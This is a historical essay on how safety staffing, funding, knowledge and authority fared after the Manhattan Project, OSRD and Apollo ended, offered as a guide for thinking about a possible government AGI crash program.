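# What happens to safety capacity after a goal-defined AGI crash program

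## Crash programs and what safety capacity consists of

A crash program is a government effort that spends heavily for a few years to reach a goal as fast as possible. The best-known American examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the Apollo program, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Some people now want governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive work, though definitions and tests for it vary. Any such project would need staff who look for ways the technology could do harm and can act on what they find. What happens to those staff after a program designed to reach one milestone has reached it?

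Charities faced a version of this question long before AI. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and in 1955 the Salk vaccine proved effective. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how the foundation then had to ask what becomes of volunteers' devotion once the job is over, a subject that David Sills of Columbia University took up in a 1957 book. According to *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), the foundation first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support, then settled on birth defects and recovered. Unlike a charity, which can choose its own new mission, a government program needs a legislature willing to fund one.

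A goal-defined program has a single stated milestone as its mandate, so reaching that milestone removes the program's reason to exist. An agency with an open-ended mission, such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds research on disease, never reaches that point. The NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, as Mowery, Nelson and Martin point out in *Technology policy and global warming*. Some programs are harder to classify. Apollo had five official goals, including scientific exploration of the Moon and American preeminence in space, but the Congressional Research Service (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, describes it as having a clear and singular goal, to land astronauts on the Moon and return them safely.

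A program of this kind can also end before reaching its milestone. In 1993, the US government and three carmakers set out to produce by 2004 an affordable family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel (Grossman, 2009, *The Apollo Fallacy and its Effect on U.S. Energy Policy*). The partnership had $1.5 billion in development funds and closed in 2001 without producing the car. Its staff had to find other work, just as they would have if it had succeeded.

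### The parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity is the people, money, knowledge and authority that let an organization find hazards and act on them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty on civil nuclear power plants, requires each member state to give its regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". An organization can lose any one of the four and keep the others, at least for a time.

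A program can lose staff while it still has funding. This is called workforce dispersal when the staff scatter to other employers or fields and working teams break up. The Manhattan Project kept spending until the end of 1946, but the historian Alex Wellerstein found in its personnel records that more than 10,000 workers left at the end of the war, many of them plant operators at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The decline continued until late 1946. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein attributes it to uncertainty about the postwar period and slow action by Congress.

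Safety staff need money for tests and equipment, and managers can withdraw it without dismissing anyone. Britain's National Health Service set up a formal research program in 1991. Mowery and colleagues write that attempts during that decade to give it a coherent strategy had little effect, generally because research funds went toward meeting health service targets instead. The program and its researchers remained while the funds were diverted. A program can guard against this with a reserved share, which is a fixed part of its budget that rules or law set aside for one purpose, such as safety research.

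Knowledge is harder to see on an organization chart. Some of it is written down. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people have not written down and perhaps cannot, and its loss has been a particular worry in nuclear weapons laboratories. Budgets and powers do not make up for missing expertise. In the 1970s the British government moved a substantial part of the Medical Research Council's funds to its health department, so that the department could commission research as a customer would. The department lacked the expertise to draw up its own research projects, and in 1981 the government gave the council back sole responsibility for basic medical research. Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, expected a related problem while Apollo was still under way. In remarks that appear in *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, he warned that as contractors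 disbanded their skilled engineering teams, the center's own employees would have to deal with unforeseen problems.

Authority is the power to make other people act on a finding, such as by delaying a launch or shutting down a plant. Knowledgeable staff often lack it. Near the end of the Manhattan Project, a group of its scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about the bomb's shift from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for use on Japan. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that people in power never took their proposals seriously and that fewer than a dozen individuals dealt with wartime policy. A safety engineer whom nobody has to obey is in the same position, although the Chicago group was arguing about the use of a weapon, which is a broader matter than preventing accidents.

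The nuclear convention also requires states to separate the regulator's functions from those of any body that promotes nuclear energy. A crash program tends to do the opposite, because the director responsible for reaching the milestone also decides how much weight to give safety objections. That authority ends with the director's post unless a law gives it to someone else or it passes to a successor body (an organization that takes over a program's staff, facilities or duties).

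### Safety assurance and safety research

Safety assurance is checking that a particular system is safe enough to use. Safety research is finding out how a class of systems can fail and how to prevent it. The same people may do both, and the difference is hard to see during a crash program, when everyone cares about only one system, but it becomes clear after the program ends.

Most of the nuclear convention concerns assurance. States must ensure that experts assess each plant before construction, before startup and throughout its life, and that each plant has enough money and qualified staff throughout its life. A plant stops counting as a nuclear installation under the treaty once its operator has permanently removed the fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning program. Assurance therefore lasts as long as the system does, and whoever runs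 the system has an obvious reason to pay for it.

Safety research has no such owner. The convention calls for updated assessments in the light of "significant new safety information", but its articles on states' obligations make nobody responsible for producing that information, beyond a duty to collect, analyze and share operating experience. The rest of the research still has to be done, and no particular plant can be charged for it. If a crash program funds this research from its own budget, the funding ends when the program closes, even if the system goes into service and its inspectors keep their jobs. An organization that keeps only its assurance work can look after its current system but may learn little about the next one.

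### What is left to do once the goal is reached

Mowery, Nelson and Martin wrote their essay against calls for a "Manhattan Project" or "Apollo Program" on climate change. Much of their case concerns markets and consumers, but part of it concerns time. In both historical programs, the government was the developer and the only customer, and it needed the result for what they call "a demanding but limited period of operation". Energy technologies, by contrast, have to run reliably for decades in many different places, and they keep changing as people use them. They argue that reaching a technical goal in that setting only begins a long process of learning, gradual improvement and monitoring. They recommend long-term support over seeking a one-time breakthrough. They also suggest that governments or researchers operate winning designs experimentally for a sustained period, partly to learn how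 safe the designs are.

The description suits Apollo better than the bomb. Grossman stresses that Apollo was a demonstration, meant to prove that the United States could reach the Moon, and that nobody intended lunar travel to become routine. When the flights ended, so did the need to check the spacecraft. The Manhattan Project left behind weapons, reactors and enrichment plants, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, to manage them. When a technology stays in use after the milestone is reached, it needs long-term monitoring that the original mandate never covered. Wellerstein judges that wartime officials explored the bomb's long-term consequences only in a rudimentary way, and the Secretary of War did not appoint a committee on end-of-war problems until May 1945, two months before the first test.

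Open-ended programs can be cut too. Mowery and colleagues show that US energy research grew when oil prices rose and shrank when they fell. They also describe a British alternative energy program that the Thatcher government cut a few years after the oil crisis that prompted it.

### How the money rose and fell

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, compared federal energy research with the two older programs. Its figures, in 2008 dollars, are these:

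| | Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | Apollo, 1960–1973 | Energy technology research, 1974–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Fiscal years | 5 | 14 | 35 |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of federal spending in peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The service found that funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly in all three cases. A budget cliff is a steep drop in funding within a few years of its peak. Energy research shows that a program can lose its funding because the emergency has passed, whether or not it has met its goals. It received about $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, as much as Apollo's average. It had several goals and had not achieved them, but funding for most of its programs dropped steadily through the 1980s as the oil crisis passed.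 Unlike the Manhattan Project, which closed, energy research continued at a lower level for decades.

A note to the service's table wrongly puts the Manhattan Project's peak funding year in 1946, after the bomb's use, which would mean that spending rose after the project had met its goal. The service took its data from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. That history's monthly accounts, as reproduced in a reader's comment beneath Wellerstein's article, add up to $939 million in 1944, $610 million in 1945 and $281 million in 1946, in the dollars of the time. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* also gives 1944 as the year of highest spending, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts it at $100 million a month by the middle of that year. The service's percentages fit 1944 too. Federal spending was about $91 billion that year, of which $939 million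 is 1.0 percent; the same calculation for 1946 gives 0.5 percent.

Spending on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo peaked before they succeeded. Manhattan Project spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, a year before Hiroshima, and had fallen 83 percent to $19 million by January 1946. Apollo's funding peaked in fiscal year 1966, three years before the landing. The Manhattan Project's early peak reflects construction. According to Brookings, the factories at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, Washington, accounted for 84 percent of spending through 1945, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent. A steep fall in total spending can therefore mainly reflect the end of construction. The Brookings breakdown doesn't list safety separately, so total spending is weak evidence of what happened to the safety staff.

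### How quickly experience drains away

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the speed at which a staff can thin out with no layoffs at all. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the experienced staff leaves each year and nobody replaces them. After *t* years the share still in place is (1 − *d*)^*t*. Setting that share to one half and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *d*).

*Moonport* (Benson and Faherty, 1978) reports that, around the time of the Moon landing, average yearly turnover at NASA's Florida launch center was 14 percent among some contractor groups and 25 percent among others. At 14 percent a year, half the original staff has left after 4.6 years, and 22 percent remain after ten. At 25 percent, half has left after 2.4 years, and 6 percent remain after ten.

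Teams break up faster than headcounts fall. If five people have to work together to analyze a hazard, and each independently has a 14 percent chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all five are still there at the end of the year is 0.86^5, or 47 percent. If each has a 25 percent chance of leaving, the chance that all five remain is 24 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, and real departures are uneven. Layoffs come in batches, and the launch center's cuts went deeper than its director had expected. A single 20 percent cut at the start would shorten the 4.6 years to 3.1. Colleagues' departures are also linked, since a canceled contract can remove a whole team in a week.

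Hiring replacements maintains headcount better than it maintains experience. Wellerstein reports that turnover among operating staff at Oak Ridge averaged 6.6 percent a month while the project was hiring on an enormous scale. If every worker had been equally likely to leave, half of those present in any given month would have left within about ten months, even if every post had stayed filled. Experience was probably lost more slowly than that, because new arrivals tend to quit more often than people who have stayed a year.

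## Safety work after the atomic bomb was built, 1945–1950

The Manhattan Project employed radiation safety staff from its early days because its leaders knew that radiation could kill. Doctors had linked it to the deaths of Marie Curie and of workers who painted watch faces with radium. Exposure limits were nearly a decade old when the project came to Oak Ridge, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology*, but nobody had worked with as much radiation as the new reactors would produce.

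At the University of Chicago, the Metallurgical Laboratory, which designed the first reactors, had a section that built detectors and monitored workers. At Los Alamos, a young doctor named Louis Hempelmann ran health and safety and regularly took blood samples from the staff, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*. A medical section at the Manhattan Project's headquarters in Oak Ridge, under the Army doctor Stafford Warren, studied how radiation affected workers. The specialists who measured radiation and worked out how to protect people from it became known as health physicists. Workers also faced toxic chemicals, high voltages, pressurized gases and explosives, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

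All these people worked to a schedule that left little room for caution. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said he set completion dates he was sure nobody could meet, so that nobody would ease up. According to Norris (2008), in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project*, Groves also ran research, development and production at the same time. His later advice for other crash programs included giving the chief absolute authority. Hempelmann's Health Group reported directly to the director of Los Alamos, which gave it direct access to the person in charge, but he was also responsible for delivering the bomb.

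The project's safety record looked good by the measures of the time. Oak Ridge and Hanford claimed injury rates 62 percent below those of private industry, and Wellerstein counts 24 fatal accidents at Los Alamos between 1943 and 1946, most in construction and only four involving scientists, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. But injury rates leave out slower harm. Hanford and Oak Ridge released large amounts of radioactive material into the Columbia and Clinch Rivers, respectively, and many records of that contamination came to light only decades later.

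### The exodus from Los Alamos

When the war ended on August 14, 1945, Los Alamos had finished its only assignment, and Congress had not yet decided who would control atomic energy. Technical activity almost stopped, according to *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account of the laboratory's next sixteen months. Truslow and Smith wrote it in 1946 and 1947, and Smith ran the division that kept the laboratory's records, so it is an insiders' account, though a fairly candid one.

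People had many reasons to leave the laboratory. The war had ended just as the academic year was starting, and universities trying to rebuild their departments offered large salaries. Graduate students had to decide whether to finish their degrees. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Nuclear testing continues* reports that the Army had drafted much of the technical staff out of college or graduate school, and that most of these soldiers were eager to get back. Some scientists thought the laboratory should become a monument, and others thought it should give up weapons for peaceful research. Living conditions were another reason to leave. In February 1946 the town's water lines froze for weeks, and residents collected water from tank trucks in buckets and pans.

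The laboratory's staff more likely reached its low point in 1946, when it had 1,200 employees according to Los Alamos Science (1983), than in October 1945. *Los Alamos*, a later history, puts the staff at 3,000 at its wartime peak and close to 1,000 by that October. A fall of two-thirds in two or three months is hard to reconcile with the details in Truslow and Smith. About 1,600 of the staff were enlisted men, who left over many months. The machine shops had as many as 120 soldiers during the war, still had 90 in January 1946 and lost the last of them by August. The eight men who had led the wartime technical divisions, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, left between November 1945 and February 1946. In October 1945 the new director, Norris Bradbury, was still planning for a decline to about a third of the wartime level.

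Even on the slower timetable, staff left far faster than in the earlier example, where yearly turnover was 14 to 25 percent. If each member of a five-person team had a one-in-three chance of staying, the chance that all five stayed was about 0.4 percent. The true chance was probably lower, because the 1,200 included new recruits.

According to the Department of Energy, Groves's most serious short-term problem after the war was keeping staff, particularly at Los Alamos. Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, used both money and pressure to keep them. The laboratory raised its salary scale in February 1946. It offered civilian jobs to capable soldiers and asked the Army to release them early if they would stay for six months. In May it announced that it would stop paying people's fares home from September, which forced the undecided to choose whether to stay. Truslow and Smith report that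 many of the scientists who stayed had turned down better-paid offers. They attribute this to interesting work, a belief that the nation needed it, loyalty to the place where many had started their careers, and the surrounding countryside.

The laboratory also took steps to keep its knowledge. Nearly all the new division leaders had long experience there. Bradbury's staff hired former colleagues as consultants, and 57 people from outside the laboratory came to a six-day technical conference in August 1946. But the "Los Alamos University", a set of lecture courses meant to help junior staff return to their studies, enrolled 678 people during working hours and hindered those trying to rebuild the laboratory.

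In the summer of 1946, Los Alamos supplied the bombs for Operation Crossroads, a series of tests against ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They performed almost exactly as well as earlier bombs of the same type, so the remaining staff could still make the existing weapon. Their ability to develop a new one was more doubtful. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1969), a history that Atomic Energy Commission officials were able to modify, describes the laboratory in early 1947 as "but a shell" of the wartime organization, with most of its famous scientists gone and its temporary buildings falling apart. Some of the commission's scientific advisers thought the laboratory's leaders were inexperienced and uninspired.

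### What happened to the safety staff

Besides the Health Group, Los Alamos had a safety group that worked to prevent accidents. Its head, Stanley Kershaw, left on September 1, 1945, and his successor, Eldon Beck, left that December. An Army consultant had recommended putting one engineer in charge of safety for both the laboratory and the military post around it. In January 1946 the post's safety engineer also took over safety for the laboratory, and the separate position of laboratory safety engineer ended.

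Truslow and Smith thought the merger worked well, except that several divisions' safety committees lost interest and began to "disintegrate". Only the machine shops, the explosives division, and the chemistry and metallurgy division kept up active programs. The last of these had employed its own full-time safety engineer since April 1945. In December 1946 the laboratory restored the position it had abolished and told the new engineer to set up a program. The exodus alone does not explain the gap of about eleven months, since the consultant had made his recommendation four days before Kershaw left. But the departures of Kershaw and Beck removed the two people best placed to keep the old arrangement working while the new one was being set up.

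The Health Group changed leaders three times in less than ten months. It also had more work, because departing staff needed interviews and medical tests before they left. The results would protect the workers and the project in any later dispute. Some workers did not appear in the health files at all. The technicians who ran the blood laboratory were leaving too. Those who remained counted 200 cells instead of 500 in one standard blood test, used one pipette instead of two, and failed to test some workers every four to six weeks as planned. Departing soldiers often would not cooperate with the urine tests that measured plutonium in the body. The group also suspended its research into how radiation changes human blood.

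Operation Crossroads took more of the group's time. Four of the group's senior members, including Hempelmann, spent part of 1946 on planning and conferences, and three of the four went to the Pacific as radiation monitors. They also helped train Army, Navy and Public Health Service doctors in a two-week course. The tests created work for people with these skills and spread the skills to other agencies, but took experts away from a laboratory that was already short of them.

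In other respects, the end of the war gave safety staff more influence. Workers who had put up with hazards during the war began to worry about them, and managers decided that a peacetime laboratory could not take chances with human life. The director ordered staff to stop any practice known to be unsafe, however important it was to the program. Nurses replaced soldiers in the first aid rooms at outlying sites, and Washington University in St. Louis set up a board to advise on medical matters. The Health Group reorganized its film badge system, which recorded wearers' radiation exposure, so that less skilled technicians could process the badges and keep more records. New employees can learn a written routine like this more easily than they can acquire an expert's judgment.

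The laboratory's accident figures reflect this mixed picture:

| | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-time injuries per million hours worked | 6.59 | 6.96 |
| Days lost per thousand hours worked | 2.49 | 8.23 |

Injuries became only slightly more common. For 1,200 employees each working 2,000 hours a year, the difference between the two rates is less than one injury a year. The number of days lost more than tripled, but a few bad accidents could have caused that. American safety engineers commonly counted a death as 6,000 lost days. If Los Alamos did the same, one death would have added 2.5 to the 1946 rate of days lost, which is over two-fifths of the increase. There is therefore little sign in these figures that ordinary safety collapsed when the staff left, though they can't show whether rare and serious dangers grew.

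### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

The most serious danger specific to Los Alamos came from its critical assembly experiments. To measure how much nuclear material a bomb or reactor needed, physicists assembled the material and a surrounding reflector by hand until a chain reaction was close to sustaining itself. On the evening of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core when he dropped one onto it. He quickly pulled the assembly apart, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died in September.

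Daghlian's fatal accident happened a week after the war ended, while he was continuing a wartime experiment with wartime methods. Kershaw and Hempelmann were still in their jobs, so the dispersal of staff cannot explain it.

Managers responded by asking the critical assembly group to report its activities to the Health Group. Louis Slotin, who led the experimenters, agreed to assign one of his men to report on monitoring. The arrangement was weak because the man worked for Slotin, whose experiments he was supposed to watch. On May 21, 1946, with seven other people in the room, Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold up one half of a metal shell above a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin died nine days later, and three of the others needed intensive medical follow-up.

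The case for blaming dispersal is stronger for Slotin's accident. The laboratory had no safety engineer, and Slotin's division was not among the three with active safety programs. The Health Group had its third leader since the war, and the laboratory had to call Hempelmann back from other work to advise on treating the victims. Slotin was preparing to leave and was showing the technique to Alvin Graves, who was to take over the work, so the demonstration might not have taken place without the dispersal.

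The dispersal of staff did not make the method dangerous. Nor was lack of skill the problem, since Slotin was one of the most experienced people in the world at such experiments. Truslow and Smith attribute the accident to a failure to obey established regulations, which means that rules existed but nobody present enforced them. They add that the accident showed this could happen "with the most senior personnel in charge". A safety engineer with no power over a senior physicist would probably have made little difference. The laboratory's habit of working by hand, formed under wartime pressure, explains both deaths better than dispersal does, though dispersal may have prompted the second fatal experiment and weakened the checks on it.

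After Slotin's death the laboratory banned critical assemblies by hand. It began converting its building in Pajarito Canyon into a control room. It also began constructing a new building for the experiments about 1,250 feet away, with earth banks between the two. Operators would watch through periscopes and television and move the material by remote control, and senior managers would have to approve each experiment. About 60 percent of the construction was complete by the end of 1946. While Slotin's former group waited for the rest, it studied how to store nuclear material safely and wrote a safety manual.

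According to Truslow and Smith, the laboratory went to this expense instead of giving up the experiments because weapon production required them and other Manhattan Project sites relied on the results. A laboratory that was closing down could have ended the danger by stopping work, but Los Alamos had to find a safer way to continue, which its ongoing weapons program paid for.

### The new commission's safety bodies

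Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over on January 1, 1947. It received more than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 employees of contractors, so the handover succeeded in preserving the workforce. Bradbury had drawn up a plan for research at Los Alamos in November 1946, but only one person at the new agency's headquarters, a commissioner, knew anything about weapons. The commissioners also spent their first three months waiting for the Senate to confirm them. Hewlett and Duncan judge that the program would have collapsed that January without its Army officers, most of whom were thinking about their next assignments.

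The Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge suffered most from the uncertainty. The University of Chicago had agreed to take them over from the chemical company Monsanto but could not find a director, and by December 1947 six candidates had turned the job down or proved unavailable. Over Christmas the commission dropped the university, gave the contract to Union Carbide and moved reactor development to the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. On New Year's Eve, Oak Ridge staff sang a bitter version of "Deck the Halls" about the decision.

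Karl Morgan also led a group of health physicists at Oak Ridge. That same winter, *Radiation Safety* (Morgan, 1948), an article in *Scientific American*, described how the health physics departments of atomic energy plants protected workers and the public. Morgan wrote that the measures had proved effective in small operations and would help with the "staggering" problems of large plants. Health physics had thus kept its own departments through the changes in management, and health physicists could point to a growing industry that would need their services.

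The commission was slower to organize medical research. Shields Warren, a pathologist, became its first director of biology and medicine in October 1947, more than two years after Hiroshima. Hewlett and Duncan explain that the wartime project had used the life sciences mainly to support industrial health and safety, and that physicists dominated the commission's research division and main advisory committee. Warren was likely to have trouble persuading the commission to pay for more than an industrial health program, so safety research still needed someone to argue for it, even though safety assurance had secure support.

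Warren had some help from an outside committee that advised on biology and medicine. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine, Seventh Meeting* (1948) show that it was meeting for the seventh time by mid-March 1948. Reactors also gave biologists a cheap and almost unlimited supply of radioactive material for tracing what happens inside living cells, so scientists far from the weapons program now had their own reasons to want the commission's biological research to continue.

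In 1947 the commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. It studied whether proposed reactors would endanger people nearby and advised the commission, which made the decisions. In 1948 the Safety and Industrial Health Advisory Board reported on safety across the commission's operations. It warned that the existing ways of disposing of radioactive waste would create very serious problems if they continued for decades. The people running the wartime project had a deadline of a year or two, so they had little reason to plan that far ahead.

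By 1950 radiation safety was prominent enough that the Atomic Energy Commission (1950) published a 230-page semiannual report on controlling radiation hazards. The commission remained the main federal agency responsible for protecting the public from nuclear hazards until 1975 (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). It also made nuclear weapons, so it combined roles that the nuclear convention would later require governments to separate.

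That arrangement put workers at risk. In 1989 the staff of a US Senate committee concluded that the weapons program had exposed large numbers of workers to potentially dangerous health risks without warning them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989). The staff's report concentrated on 1947 to 1954, when the commission was rapidly expanding production because it feared Soviet progress, and drew on the records of a commission advisory committee that met in October 1948. In those years the commission was also building its biology division and advisory boards. It had safety staff and was learning more about radiation, but many of the workers at risk were not told what its experts knew.

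### How far the demand for weapons kept the work alive

Nobody in 1945 had a plan for preserving the Manhattan Project's safety staff. Groves at first tried only to hold the organization together until Congress acted. Early in 1946 he began to plan further ahead and extended the operating contracts at the major sites into 1947, except at Hanford, where DuPont insisted on leaving and General Electric replaced it. Groves and his deputy also kept the research laboratories going with modest, short-term projects, but did not settle the laboratories' purpose.

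The commission's scientific advisers discussed that question on February 2, 1947. J. Robert Oppenheimer, their chairman, wanted to give reactors at least as much weight as weapons, because producing electricity might change how the public saw atomic energy. Fermi shared that hope but thought the international situation required putting weapons first. Most of the others agreed with Fermi, out of what Hewlett and Duncan call "a sense of duty, not enthusiasm". They decided that the first aim should be to revive Los Alamos and speed up weapons research.

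The Atomic Energy Act also provided for safety but ranked it below defense. A paper on civil defense by the head of biology and medicine at the Atomic Energy Commission quotes the act's declaration that defense and security were the "paramount objective" of atomic energy. It also lists six provisions that partly expressed a policy of guarding against atomic hazards.

The commission spent heavily on new technical buildings and housing at Los Alamos, and the laboratory grew from 1,200 employees in 1946 to 3,000 in 1954. More production meant more workers handling radioactive material, who needed badges, blood tests and health physicists. The safety organization would probably have shrunk if the country had stopped making bombs, because the project's biggest plants existed to make bomb material and most of the radiation hazards came from running them.

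Demand for weapons explains only part of what survived. It gave the commission a reason to monitor its workers, but it did not require a biology division with wider interests or a committee to ask whether reactors would endanger people living nearby. The commission chose to create both, and had the legal authority and budget to do so because Congress had made it a permanent civilian agency. Demand for weapons sometimes also worked against safety. It drew senior health staff to Bikini in 1946, and it drove the expansion during which, according to the Senate staff, workers were not given warnings.

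The experience left Bradbury worried about how much depended on Los Alamos. In a letter of November 1946, parts of which the Y-12 National Security Complex has published, he argued that spreading the necessary techniques to other places would make a major accident at Los Alamos less serious for the nation. The United States again risked losing weapons know-how decades later, when it stopped testing.

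### The research office that planned to close

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a second wartime agency, ended very differently. Under the engineer Vannevar Bush, it ran most of the government's civilian war research, including radar, penicillin production and malaria treatment, as well as the early work on fission before the Army took that over. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calculates that OSRD spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. About 1,500 of these came from its weapons research branch and 570 from its Committee on Medical Research. Roughly 100 covered fission.

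The office was small for so large a program, with 850 full-time employees and 1,500 people in all at its peak. It paid universities and companies to do research instead of hiring scientists directly, which made it easier to close. When a contract ended, a professor still had a job at the university, and often the same laboratory and colleagues. Los Alamos had brought its staff from all over the country to an isolated mesa, so they had to choose between staying and leaving.

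Bush expected the office to be temporary and began planning its closure in 1944. The staff let some contracts run out and passed others to the Army and Navy, and the office formally closed at the end of 1947. The US Public Health Service, which had an open-ended mission, took over a group of unfinished medical contracts in 1946, and its National Institutes of Health turned them into research grants. These grants helped start the program through which the NIH still funds scientists at universities.

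Hewlett and Duncan write that Bush had worried as early as 1941 that research vital to defense would disappear when the office closed. He proposed a permanent national foundation to support science, but the bill stalled in Congress in 1946, and the National Science Foundation did not open until 1950. In the meantime, Bush set up a temporary board to coordinate the armed services' research, but the board had no authority over the services' internal affairs.

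Only some of the office's laboratories lasted. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar and had over 4,000 employees at its peak, shut down soon after the war. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University still operate today. The first had worked on rockets and the second on fuzes that set off shells near their targets, and the armed forces still wanted both after the war. Military demand therefore mattered here too, even though the office had planned to close.

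People carried some of the office's experience elsewhere. The Harvard biochemist Baird Hastings, who had served on its Committee on Medical Research, was advising the Atomic Energy Commission on biology and medicine by 1948. The national pool of medical scientists was small enough that knowledge could move between agencies through individuals, even if no one had arranged a transfer.

Gross and Sampat also studied the office's lasting effects, using data on all its contracts from the US National Archives. They found that ten states received about 90 percent of the spending by both the weapons and medical branches. They concluded that the wartime research changed the direction of American innovation after the war and helped technology hubs grow around the country. This is good evidence that a temporary program can have lasting effects on inventors and places. But Gross and Sampat measured innovation,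 and their data cannot show whether the laboratories that produced new technology after the office closed kept anyone whose job was to look for hazards.

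## NASA's budget and workforce around the Moon landing, 1966–1975

Apollo's decline is easier to trace than that of the wartime programs because NASA, the civilian space agency that ran it, stayed open and kept counting its staff. The decline began three years before NASA's astronauts landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969. According to NZPA-Reuter's *American Space Programme Diminishes*, space employment fell from 420,000 in 1966 to fewer than 300,000 in April 1968 and was still dropping by 4,000 a month.

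Most of these people had joined within a few years. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts contractors' staff at 36,500 in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's civil service grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, gives a peak of 433,000 people, including 10,000 at universities. He writes that the total had fallen by 190,000 by 1969 and was down to 126,000 by 1974.

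The table below adds civil service counts from *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) and later budgets from *NASA Historical Data Book, Volume IV* (Gawdiak and Fedor, 1994). Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, which developed the Saturn rockets, has its own column because it lost more staff than any other center that stayed open.

| Year | NASA budget | Permanent civil servants | Of these, at Marshall | Everyone on NASA work |
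|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | – | – | 420,000 |
| 1967 | – | 34,126 | 7,272 | – |
| 1968 | $4.8 billion | 32,471 | 6,440 | under 300,000 |
| 1969 | just under $4 billion | 31,733 | 6,149 | about 243,000 |
| 1970 | $3.7 billion | 31,500 (planned) | 5,851 (planned) | – |
| 1971 | $3.3 billion | – | – | – |
| 1972 | – | – | 5,377 | – |
| 1974 | just over $3 billion | – | 4,564 (ceiling) | 126,000 |
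| 1975 | – | – | 4,100 | – |

The budgets for 1966 and 1968 are press figures for spending, so changes from them to the later figures are approximate. Between 1966 and 1974, NASA's budget roughly halved in dollars while consumer prices rose by about half, which cut the budget's purchasing power by about two-thirds.

Part of the fall was normal, as it had been when the Manhattan Project finished building its factories. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) treats the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 as a sign that Apollo was moving from development into operation. The Michoud plant in New Orleans, where contractors assembled the Saturn rockets' first stages, employed 13,000 people in 1966 and 7,000 by April 1968. The plant had passed its busiest period, but it had also been ordered to stretch out production.

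Congress accounted for much of the rest. In August 1967 it cut about $500 million from NASA's budget request, and that year it also cut $43 million from the account that paid salaries. Until then the White House's Bureau of the Budget had usually made the cuts. Levine attributes the cuts to the Vietnam War, the Johnson administration's social programs, an overheated economy and a balance-of-payments deficit, none of which related to NASA's performance.

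Between 1969 and 1974, NASA's total budget fell by about a quarter, but its appropriation for research and development fell by 35 percent, from $3.4 billion to $2.2 billion. Gawdiak and Fedor explain that administration took a growing share of the remaining budget.

### Why contractors lost more people

Kennedy Space Center, the launch site in Florida, had about 26,000 staff at its peak in 1968. In April 1969 its director, Kurt Debus, told local leaders that a smaller budget would cut its staff from 23,500 to 18,500 by the end of June 1970. Debus hoped that the contractors' high turnover would cover most of the cut, since many of their staff would see the first landing as a good time to leave. Benson and Faherty report that the center had 16,235 people by mid-1970, a fall of 31 percent instead of the planned 21. Even if everyone had left at 25 percent a year, the highest turnover rate among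 the contractors, and nobody had been replaced, the center would have lost only about 6,700 people in those 14 months. It lost nearly 7,300. The number working on Apollo launches fell by half from its 1968 high of 17,000.

Almost all of these losses were among contractors. The first row of this comparison is Kennedy's totals minus the civil servants, and the Huntsville figures come from *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, a chapter of Marshall's official history.

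| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff at Kennedy | about 23,100 (1968) | about 13,400 (mid-1970) | −42% |
| Civil servants at Kennedy | 2,917 (June 1968) | 2,880 (mid-1970) | −1% |
| Prime contractors' staff in the Huntsville area | 9,785 (fiscal 1965) | 3,165 (fiscal 1969) | −68% |
| Civil servants at Marshall | 7,272 (July 1967) | 6,149 (June 1969) | −15% |

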